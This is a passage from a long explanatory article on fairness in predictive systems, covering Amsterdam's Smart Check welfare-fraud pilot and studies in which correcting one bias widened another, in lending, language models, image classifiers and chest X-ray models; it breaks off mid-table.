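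The model was 29 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by the city's measure, and 70 per cent more likely by the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order. Dutch applicants fared worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

Because the base rates differ, a model can meet the city's standard and still wrongly flag a larger share of blameless applicants in one group than in the other. Had the model wrongly flagged exactly 13.70 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard. But only 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing in their applications to investigate, against 53 per cent of the Dutch, so the wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. The model would have flagged 34 per cent of blameless non-Dutch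 applicants and 26 per cent of blameless Dutch ones.

Base rates of 47 and 60 per cent are surprisingly high given that caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent. The tested applications may have been an unusual selection, or the experts may have judged many applications worth investigating that a caseworker would have let through. Either way, there was reason to doubt that gaps measured on these applications would be the same among ordinary applicants.

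In the test, the model was also almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, and 14 per cent more likely if they were a man.

The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before they introduce a predictive system. In contrast to the first model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

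This doesn't prove that the caseworkers favoured non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as false only if the investigators find nothing to justify it. If the investigators were stricter about non-Dutch applicants' paperwork, they would uphold more of the flags on those applicants, and the caseworkers would appear to have made fewer mistakes about them.

### Reweighting the training data

The project team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not remove the bias against migrants. They used reweighting, a form of debiasing that makes some training cases count more than others.

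In an invented training set of 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones are labelled worth investigating. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 50 such cases. In the usual form of the method, the developers calculate each case's weight by dividing the expected number by the actual number.

| Label | Western | Non-Western |
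|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

They then train the model again. An error on a case with a weight of 1.25 now counts about 50% more than an error on a case with a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, being non-Western is unrelated to the label, so an input that helped only as a proxy for nationality no longer improves predictions, and the model relies on it less. The labels and inputs stay the same, and scoring a new application doesn't require the applicant's nationality.

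Amsterdam followed this pattern by giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had merited investigation and less to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for non-Western applicants.

Reweighting breaks the link between group and label in the training data, but it doesn't directly set the false positive share, so the city had to test the new model. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had largely gone. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

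The gap between men and women remained because the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened the difference. The city had not noticed this, and a spokesperson said that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

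One possible reason is that when a model relies less on some inputs, it relies more on others, some of which may be related to having children. Researchers have since looked for such side effects in controlled experiments, where the causes are easier to identify.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials of a similar problem in a letter. He wrote that reweighting might help people with a migration background as a whole but still leave the model unfair to women among them. If the city corrected that, the model might then be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect.

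### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot in the summer of 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, and April to August according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam.

The model was now 22 per cent more likely to flag a woman wrongly than a man, and more likely to flag a Dutch applicant wrongly than a non-Dutch one. Both gaps had reversed since the test of the first model. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them justified. Instead, the number of investigations rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers did the screening.

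According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports based its less favourable verdict on totals that the city had calculated, but the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its totals for the reweighted model did not quite match those in its own bias report.

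It is also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their past record for comparison. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine the model. In April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project.

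### Why the gaps reversed

The simplest explanation is chance. Of the nearly 1,600 applications, only the wrongly flagged ones count towards the false positive share. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22 per cent more. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that wide about 15 per cent of the time. With 160 and 196 wrong flags, the relative gap would be the same, but such a model would produce one at least that wide only about 3 per cent of the time. The strength of the finding therefore depends on how many wrong flags there were.

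Two findings count against the explanation that reweighting overcorrected the model, pushing it so far away from flagging migrants that it began to flag the Dutch instead. In the city's test after reweighting, the nationality gap had nearly disappeared but had not reversed, so if the weights were too strong, they were too strong only for the people who applied in 2023. The gap between men and women also reversed in the pilot, though nobody had tried to correct it and it had remained after reweighting.

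That makes it more likely that the applicants had changed, or at least that they differed from the people in the earlier data. The weights balanced a set of past investigations, but the method doesn't ensure that they will balance a group of people with different incomes, addresses and benefit histories.

The threshold was probably too low for these applicants. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the training cases were worth investigating and that a score of 0.56 correctly meant a 56 per cent chance that a case was one of them, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7 per cent of applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even. Provided the applicants are otherwise similar, the odds at a score of 0.56 fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.1 to 1, which is roughly a 9 per cent chance. To flag only people with a chance above 56 per cent, the city would have had to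 raise the threshold to about 0.94.

The 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not a true base rate, so this is only a rough guide, though it fits the surplus of investigations. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and points out that the city could easily have raised it. But a low threshold explains only why there were too many flags, not why the wrong flags shifted towards women and the Dutch.

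The labels might explain that. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had before it. The model and the caseworkers had little in common, but city investigators decided whether the flags from each were justified. If the investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than others, any screening method would seem to make more mistakes about those two groups. However, the experts who re-examined flagged applications in 2022 found the opposite pattern. For this explanation to hold, they would have had to judge by a different standard from the investigators in the pilot, which is possible given how subjective the label was.

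The city could have distinguished between some of these explanations by having two people judge the same applications without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality, or by running the original model on the 2023 applications. If the original model had also flagged too many Dutch people, reweighting would not have been the cause. A mismatch between the old cases and the new applicants seems to me the most likely cause, and chance almost as likely.

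### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports compared the models before and after reweighting and found that the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had narrowed, but the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. According to Lighthouse Reports, this was mathematically guaranteed because reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another when base rates differ.

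The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute prove only that certain gaps can't all be zero at once. Narrowing one gap doesn't always widen another, as Amsterdam's own figures show. Suppose the city had kept the first model but cancelled a random third of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, a third of flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
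| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% | 61% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Four of the gaps shrink, and the fifth stays the same because cancelling flags at random doesn't change how often the remaining ones are right. This correction is possible, but it may not be worthwhile. The city would miss about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, up from 41 per cent, and it would openly treat people differently by nationality.

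Elzayn and Goldin's fixed total of unfairness doesn't rescue the claim either, because Smart Check's scores were not calibrated across the whole population.

Lighthouse Reports calls the harm to parents unavoidable too. The COMPAS theorems support this claim even less, because they compare measures for the same pair of groups and don't cover effects on a third. Reweighting did make things worse for parents in Amsterdam, but another correction, or the same one with parents included in the weights, might not have.

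### What the testing caught, and when

The test on past applications revealed the bias against migrants and men before the model had affected anyone. The test worked because the city had decided in advance which measure mattered and was prepared to cancel the project based on the result.

The same data also made the model look fairer than it was. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that its model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains that statement, though it also lists the algorithm as out of use. The audit failed more plainly in the parents' case, because the reporters found the gap by asking the city for figures it could have calculated itself.

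The reversed bias became visible only in the live pilot, when flags could already lead to investigations. Some of the nearly 1,600 applicants were investigated because of the model, although caseworkers would have flagged a number of them anyway. The harm was limited because the pilot was short and the city measured errors by group throughout. But the city seems to have missed an inexpensive intermediate step. It could have run the reweighted model silently on new applications for a few months while caseworkers kept making the decisions, and had experts check a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. This would probably have revealed the surplus of flags and perhaps the reversed gaps, without anyone being investigated because of the model.

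The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism persuaded the developers to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end. It argued that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

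### Whether the city should have built it

On a favourable reading, the safeguards worked. The city tried the idea on a small scale, measured the results, published much of what it found and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He said Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his advice to the city in November 2023, he argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify that risk. He would rather the city look for people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply for them.

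In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more general case against using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future. They found that the same objections applied to all eight uses they examined, including that the target is not what the decision-maker really cares about, that the training data don't match the people the system is used on, and that technical corrections can't by themselves remove differences between groups. They argue that redesigning a system does not easily overcome these objections, so developers should have to show that it is not harmful before anyone uses it.

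Their argument only partly applies to Smart Check. The system predicts whether an application contains an error, which an investigator can often establish within weeks, rather than what somebody will do years later. That removes one of the usual reasons for thinking such predictions hopeless. But the objections about targets and training data apply very well to Amsterdam, and by their standard of proof the city was right to stop.

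Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that stopping was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and de Zwart's worry about overlapping groups applies to them too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

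This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that abandoning the model removed the discrimination. It is weaker against the critics in Amsterdam, most of whom never defended the old process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that her group had always called it discriminatory. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients with their cases, feared that software would make mistakes harder to correct because officials could hide behind it. The roughly €535,000 that the city estimates it spent could also have paid for other things, and Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalls a colleague suggesting more staff to talk to people in person.

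Better procedures may not lead the people affected to trust AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which cites Smart Check, describes a study in which offering a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. People who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted it.

Amsterdam has no plans to try again. Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, told reporters in March 2025 that it would not use AI to assess applicants. The city has repeatedly postponed the report it promised on human bias in the welfare process. In the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink concedes that the city can't prevent bias because every human being has some. The letter announces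 a pilot in which staff will still check people when something looks suspicious, but will also check others at random to find out whether bias plays a part.

Random checks would give the city outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which it lacked throughout the Smart Check project. It could then estimate how often each group's claims contain errors and which errors its staff tend to overlook. But if the Participation Council's figure of 3 per cent is right and holds for the people checked, a thousand random checks would find about 30 cases of fraud, too few to compare many groups. The city would also check some 970 people without finding fraud.

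## Experiments in which reducing one bias increased another

In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. One city's records can't show how common this is, but researchers can find out by training the same model with and without a correction and comparing the results for groups that the correction ignored.

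In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used 11 debiasing methods to correct for one protected attribute and checked what happened to another. Their five datasets each recorded sex and either race or age. The models predicted high income, reoffending (the COMPAS data), missed payments and, for two datasets, heavy use of medical care. The researchers used four types of model and three measures of fairness: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Combining the datasets, attributes, model types and measures gave 120 scenarios for each method. They repeated every experiment 20 times, each with a different split of the records into training and test data.

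On average, correcting for one attribute widened the gap on the other in 57.5 per cent of scenarios. The worst method, Fair-SMOTE, did so in 88.3 per cent.

The average overstates the harm, because random variation would widen the gap slightly in about half the scenarios even if a correction had no effect on the second attribute. A better measure is the share of scenarios in which the gap grew by a large and statistically significant amount, which averaged 29.1 per cent but varied greatly between methods.

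| Method | What it changes | Gap on the other attribute grew | Grew by a large amount | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Input values | 54.2% | 1.7% | −0.5% |
| Reweighting | Weights of training cases | 49.2% | 2.5% | −0.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Model's outputs | 22.5% | 3.3% | −1.7% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Model's outputs | 37.5% | 4.2% | −1.3% |
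| MAAT | Combines a fair model with an accurate one | 29.2% | 4.2% | −0.1% |
| FairMask | Protected attribute in new cases | 50.0% | 18.3% | −0.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 64.2% | 40.0% | +0.3% |
| Prejudice remover | Training | 70.8% | 45.0% | −0.4% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Training data, by adding invented records | 88.3% | 63.3% | −5.4% |
| Reject option classification | Outputs near the threshold | 85.0% | 68.3% | −6.7% |
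| Meta fair classifier | Training | 81.7% | 69.2% | −7.4% |

Five of the 11 methods caused large side effects in fewer than 5 per cent of scenarios. Reweighting was one of them, so the result for parents in Amsterdam was not typical of the method, at least on these datasets. The three methods that caused large side effects most often also lost the most accuracy, but adversarial debiasing caused them in 40 per cent of scenarios without losing any accuracy.

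Chen and colleagues also found fewer side effects where the two attributes were positively correlated, meaning that people in the advantaged group on one were more likely to be in the advantaged group on the other. This makes sense, because if two attributes always coincided, correcting one would correct both. But the evidence is weak, because the attributes were almost uncorrelated in all five datasets, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. The two medical datasets also had almost identical correlations, yet the gap grew in about 69 per cent of scenarios in one and 50 per cent in the other.

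### Balancing one attribute and unbalancing another

Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records until the outcomes are balanced across the groups for one attribute. Chen and colleagues explain that this can leave the data less balanced for another attribute. Reweighting records can have the same effect. Suppose a lender has records of 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women repaid their loans. Overall, half of the people under 30 repaid, as did half of the older people. The lender reweights the records so that half of each sex counts as having repaid.

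| | Men | Men, weighted | Women | Women, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, repaid | 12 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Under 30, defaulted | 8 | 10 | 36 | 30 |
| 30 or over, repaid | 48 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| 30 or over, defaulted | 32 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

The weighting removed the gap between men and women, but in the weighted data 56 per cent of the younger people repaid (50 of 90), compared with 45 per cent of the older ones (50 of 110). Most of the women who repaid were young, so giving them more weight also gave more weight to young people who repaid. A model trained on these data would rate younger applicants higher, although younger people were no more likely to repay in the original records. The lender could have avoided this by weighting the four combinations of sex and age separately, so that half of each counted as having repaid.

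Reject option classification changes decisions close to the threshold, giving favorable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavorable ones to the advantaged group. If a lender uses it to correct for sex, white women just below the threshold get loans and non-white men just above it are refused, which widens the gap between races. Chen and colleagues think these two groups are especially likely to be near the threshold because each has one advantage and one disadvantage.

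A quota can also hurt the people who were already worst off. In *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*, Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) imagine equally able candidates who are green or orange and are also stars or circles. Assessors overrate greens by half a standard deviation and underrate stars by one and a half. But 80 per cent of greens are stars, compared with 20 per cent of oranges, so greens get lower average ratings and appear to suffer from colour bias. A quota for greens takes places from oranges, including some of the few held by orange stars, whom assessors underrate most. Green circles gain places even though assessors already overrate them.

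Smirnov and colleagues used wage data on 5,779 City of Chicago employees to simulate a quota for women in the best-paid positions. Men who worked part-time were already underrepresented in those positions, and the quota reduced their number further. In their model, a quota can also lower the average ability of the people selected, but only if the two attributes (here, sex and part-time work) are correlated.

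### Stereotypes in language models

Language models estimate what text is likely to come next. Unlike a table of loan records, they have no column for age that a developer can see. They don't score people by themselves, but developers can build systems on them that do. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten of these models. They aimed each method at one kind of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then measured all four kinds.

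Their test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, the irrelevant continuation is about dogs' tails. The coherence score is the percentage of examples in which the model rates at least one of the two relevant continuations as more likely than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite, so 50 means no preference either way. A third score combines them:

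combined score = coherence × (the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus the stereotype score) ÷ 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction lowers its stereotype score to 55 but also lowers its coherence to 75, the combined score falls to 75 × 45/50 = 67.5, although the model has become less biased.

The combined score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of the 160 experiments. The combined scores for the other kinds worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of measurements, but that figure includes losses of coherence, so it doesn't measure how often a correction made a model more prejudiced. Looking at stereotype scores alone, Chand and colleagues found a dense cluster of cases in which the targeted bias fell and another rose. On average, coherence fell in seven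 of the ten models.

The corrections also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit, which changes some of a model's internal weights, lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 per cent of runs. An instruction in the prompt to avoid stereotypes did so in 45 per cent, and the two remaining methods in 42.5 and 35 per cent.

The two remaining methods change the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Researchers can treat gender as a direction in the space these numbers describe. Chand and colleagues found this direction by comparing the model's numbers for phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtracted the part of a text's representation that lay along it. One method did this in a single layer of the model and the other in the last five layers.

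If a model represents gender and religion in overlapping ways, removing one will change the other. For example, in a representation with only two numbers, the gender direction might be (1, 0) and the religion direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a text's numbers by the matching numbers in the religion direction and adding the results gives the text's association with religion. A text at (−3, 4) scores −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4. Removing gender moves it to (0, 4) and raises its score to 3.2, because the gender part had been cancelling some of the association. For a text at (3, 4), removing gender lowers the score from 5 to 3.2. If the two directions were at right angles, removing gender would not change the religion score.

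Chand and colleagues infer this kind of overlap from the pattern of side effects, which is plausible, but they did not observe it inside the models. One direction may not even capture a single attribute. In *BendVLM*, a paper on models that match words to pictures, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that removing gender from "nurse" probably requires a different change from removing it from "handyman". In their illustration, subtracting the gender direction from "doctor" only halved the difference in how closely the word matched pictures of male and female doctors.

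The ten models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so larger models may lose less. Only 78 of the test examples concerned religion, so a single changed answer moved the religion score by 1.3 points. This may be why religion showed both the biggest improvements and the biggest deteriorations. Critics have also questioned whether some of StereoSet's examples describe harmful stereotypes. Results can also depend on the choice of test. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) applied its own measure and found that debiasing methods generally failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

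### Blocking one shortcut and exposing another

A model can also go wrong by learning a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A proxy for race or sex can be a shortcut. Researchers have studied shortcuts mostly in images, where they can control which ones are present.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. Each picture showed a car against a city or country background, beside a city or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each matched the car in 95 per cent of the training pictures. A model trained to recognise the type of car also learned to use the background and the object as shortcuts.

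Li and colleagues then tried four correction methods that require someone to label the shortcut. These are the results for one of them, which resamples the training data to balance it.

| Shortcuts corrected | Accuracy on pictures like the training set | Change when only the background misleads | Change when only the object misleads | Change when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
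| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 points | −36.4 points | −35.8 points |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 points | +2.5 points | −62.4 points |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 points | −0.3 points | −6.3 points |

Correcting the object shortcut made the background gap almost four times as large. All four methods widened the gap for whichever shortcut they left uncorrected, by between 21 and 290 per cent. Correcting both together shrank both gaps, but resampling also made the model much less accurate, probably because only one training picture in 400 had both a misleading background and a misleading object. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each type of altered picture, kept all the gaps below 6 points and was 96.7 per cent accurate.

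*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a model deprived of one shortcut doesn't necessarily rely more on the other. The paper uses a simplified model that adds up weighted evidence from the object itself and from each shortcut. Suppose the car has a weight of 3, the background 4 and the nearby object 2. The weight of a misleading shortcut is subtracted, and the model is right if the total is above zero.

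| What misleads | Nothing blocked | Object blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Object only | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Background only | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Both | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | −1 | 3 |

Blocking the object shortcut makes the model wrong about pictures with a misleading background, because the background still counts for 4 and the object no longer offsets it. In a similar example from Ferrara, two biases in a lender's model cancel out, so removing either one would expose the other.

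Alavi proves that blocking a shortcut turns a group from right to wrong exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's total was above zero but no greater than the shortcut's weight. If the car had counted for 5 instead of 3, the total for pictures with a misleading background would have dropped from 3 to 1, and the pictures would have stayed right. The lowest total in the table rises with each shortcut blocked, and Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy for the worst-off group never falls.

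Results were similar with photographs of birds, where a model had learned to rely on the background and a watermark. Blocking the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Blocking both shortcuts raised it to 98.2 per cent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, correcting only one shortcut always improved accuracy on the pictures where both misled, which also fits the theory.

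None of this helps with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests of these corrections mainly check for known shortcuts, although the model may have switched to an unknown one.

### Adjusted thresholds and levelling down

An organisation that can't retrain a model, perhaps because it bought the model from someone else, can still set a different threshold for each group. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used program that does this on data about criminal justice, income, law students, loans, health care and schools. When used to equalise selection rates, the program narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points.

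Most of the failures among the large gaps came from how Narla measured the gaps. Narla defined a gap as the difference between the selection rates of the most and least often selected groups, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, four of the five failures became improvements. In the fifth, the program had chosen its thresholds on the training records, which the model had learned almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3. However, five of the nine successes came from a single dataset of law students, which Narla used twice.

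The evidence that threshold adjustment harms nearly fair models is weaker still. The four cases came from only two sets of loan data. Three got worse, but in two of those the groups were types of business rather than people, and in the third the gap grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The biggest increase, from 0.9 to 3.1 points, was for small-business loans, where the adjusted model predicted default for 16 to 19 per cent of borrowers instead of about 2 per cent. When a model flags that many more borrowers, even a small relative difference between groups becomes a gap of several points. The same adjustment made the model fairer when measured by the ratio of flag rates. Partnerships had been flagged 0.65 times as often as corporations, and the ratio rose to 1.04.

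The jump in predicted defaults is a sign of levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. If a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another, it can close the gap by refusing 20 more people in the first group, without helping anyone in the second.

In Narla's data from Lending Club, an online lender, even the disadvantaged group was worse off after the adjustment. Before it, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but they had risen from less than 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in all four groups, while only 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have turned away far more poor borrowers than before.

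Equality may not have caused all of this, because the program also changed the model's objective by choosing thresholds that gave equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on people who repaid. Narla did not test that change separately. Whatever the cause, anyone who checked only the ratio between rich and poor would have recorded a success.

### Whether side effects are necessary

The COMPAS theorems don't cover effects on other groups. On any single measure, a system can be fair for several attributes at once. If a system selects 30 per cent of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, it also selects 30 per cent of each sex and each race. The same holds for error rates and calibration, because a group's figure is an average of its subgroups' figures.

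So reducing bias on one attribute often increases it on another, but this is not mathematically necessary. Avoiding the increase can still mean levelling down again. If a model predicts one group's outcomes poorly, giving every other group the same error rates may require making worse predictions about them.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, correcting for two attributes together reduced accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, by an average of 2.4 per cent rather than 2.1. However, the average loss on another measure, the F1 score, roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The F1 score combines how often a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. It matters most when an outcome is rare. Only about 17 per cent of people in the medical data were heavy users of care, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be about 83 per cent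 accurate but would not identify any heavy users.

How well joint correction works also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two of the four combinations, such as white men and non-white women. Reweighting reduced this gap in 90 per cent of scenarios and MAAT in 98 per cent, but reject option classification did so in only 7 per cent. The developer also has to correct for the attributes at the same time because, as Chen and colleagues point out, weights chosen for a second attribute can undo those chosen for the first.

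Another way to avoid side effects is to train many models and choose the least discriminatory of those that are accurate enough. This can work because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. For example, one model might make 16 mistakes about women and 4 about men, while another makes 10 about each. Switching from the first model to the second would not reduce accuracy.

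Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a search like this would often find a less harmful method. Reweighting, MAAT and adversarial debiasing all kept accuracy within 0.3 per cent of the original, but they caused large side effects in 2.5, 4.2 and 40 per cent of scenarios respectively. A developer who measured both attributes could have avoided most of the harm by choosing a different method. In one of Narla's tests on the law students, adjusted thresholds reduced the racial gaps in selection rates from 33 to 34 points to about 1 point in all three types of model. Two of the models lost about 15 points of accuracy, while the third, a random forest, lost only 1. But when Narla required equal error rates instead, the random forest improved least.

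Searching among equally accurate scores that are calibrated overall can't lower Elzayn and Goldin's fixed total of unfairness, but it can reduce gaps in selection rates, which the total does not include. The more models a developer tries, the more likely it is that the chosen one did well on the test data only by chance, so the developer needs to check that model on new records.

A search and a joint correction also both require someone to choose which groups to measure and to have data on them. Amsterdam's bias analysis did not consider parents, so neither approach would have protected them. Adding every attribute that might matter soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and most datasets contain too few people in most of these combinations to measure a gap. Multicalibration is an attempt to avoid this problem.

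## Chest X-rays and job applications: fairness that did not always carry over to new settings

Most of the experiments described so far tested a correction on records from the same dataset used to train the model. But a hospital that buys diagnostic software has different patients and X-ray machines from those the developers had, and an employer that uses a language model to sort job applications may write its own instructions for it. In both fields, researchers have taken models that looked fair in one setting and measured their fairness again in another.

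### Demographic information in X-ray models

A model trained to find disease in chest X-rays also picks up signs of the patient's age, sex and race, including some that radiologists can't see. If one group in the training images has more disease than another, the model may use these signs as a shortcut. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston to find out how much this matters.

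The models' four tasks were to recognise fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, and an image with nothing wrong. For each task, the researchers used ordinary training and five alternatives meant to make a model fairer or more robust. They worked with four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined) and repeated everything with 12 choices of technical settings and three random starting points.

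The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom a model missed. For the three diseases, that share is the false negative rate. For "nothing wrong", it is the false positive rate, because a false positive there means telling an ill person that they are healthy. Models trained in the ordinary way had gaps on all four attributes, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points.

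Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information a model encoded. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to make the diagnosis. The researchers froze the network up to that last layer and trained a simple statistical model to predict the patient's group from the numbers alone. The better it predicted, the more information about the group the numbers contained. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the chance that the simple model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

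Models that encoded more about a group tended to have wider gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "nothing wrong" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. This doesn't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, since a model can encode information it doesn't use for diagnosis.

### What the corrections achieved in Boston

In detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients. Two of the alternatives, GroupDRO and DANN, closed this gap while keeping about the same overall accuracy. GroupDRO gives extra weight during training to whichever group the model performs worst on. DANN trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal values, and penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate.

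In the "nothing wrong" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The COMPAS theorems predict this conflict when base rates differ, and here it means that the same score may stand for different risks in young and old patients. The models with smaller error-rate gaps also had worse F1 scores.

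### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other collections of X-rays, which differed from Boston's in their mix of patients and in how common illness was.

| Collection | Images | Nothing wrong | Collapsed lung | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (training) | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
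| Bethesda, Maryland (NIH) | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
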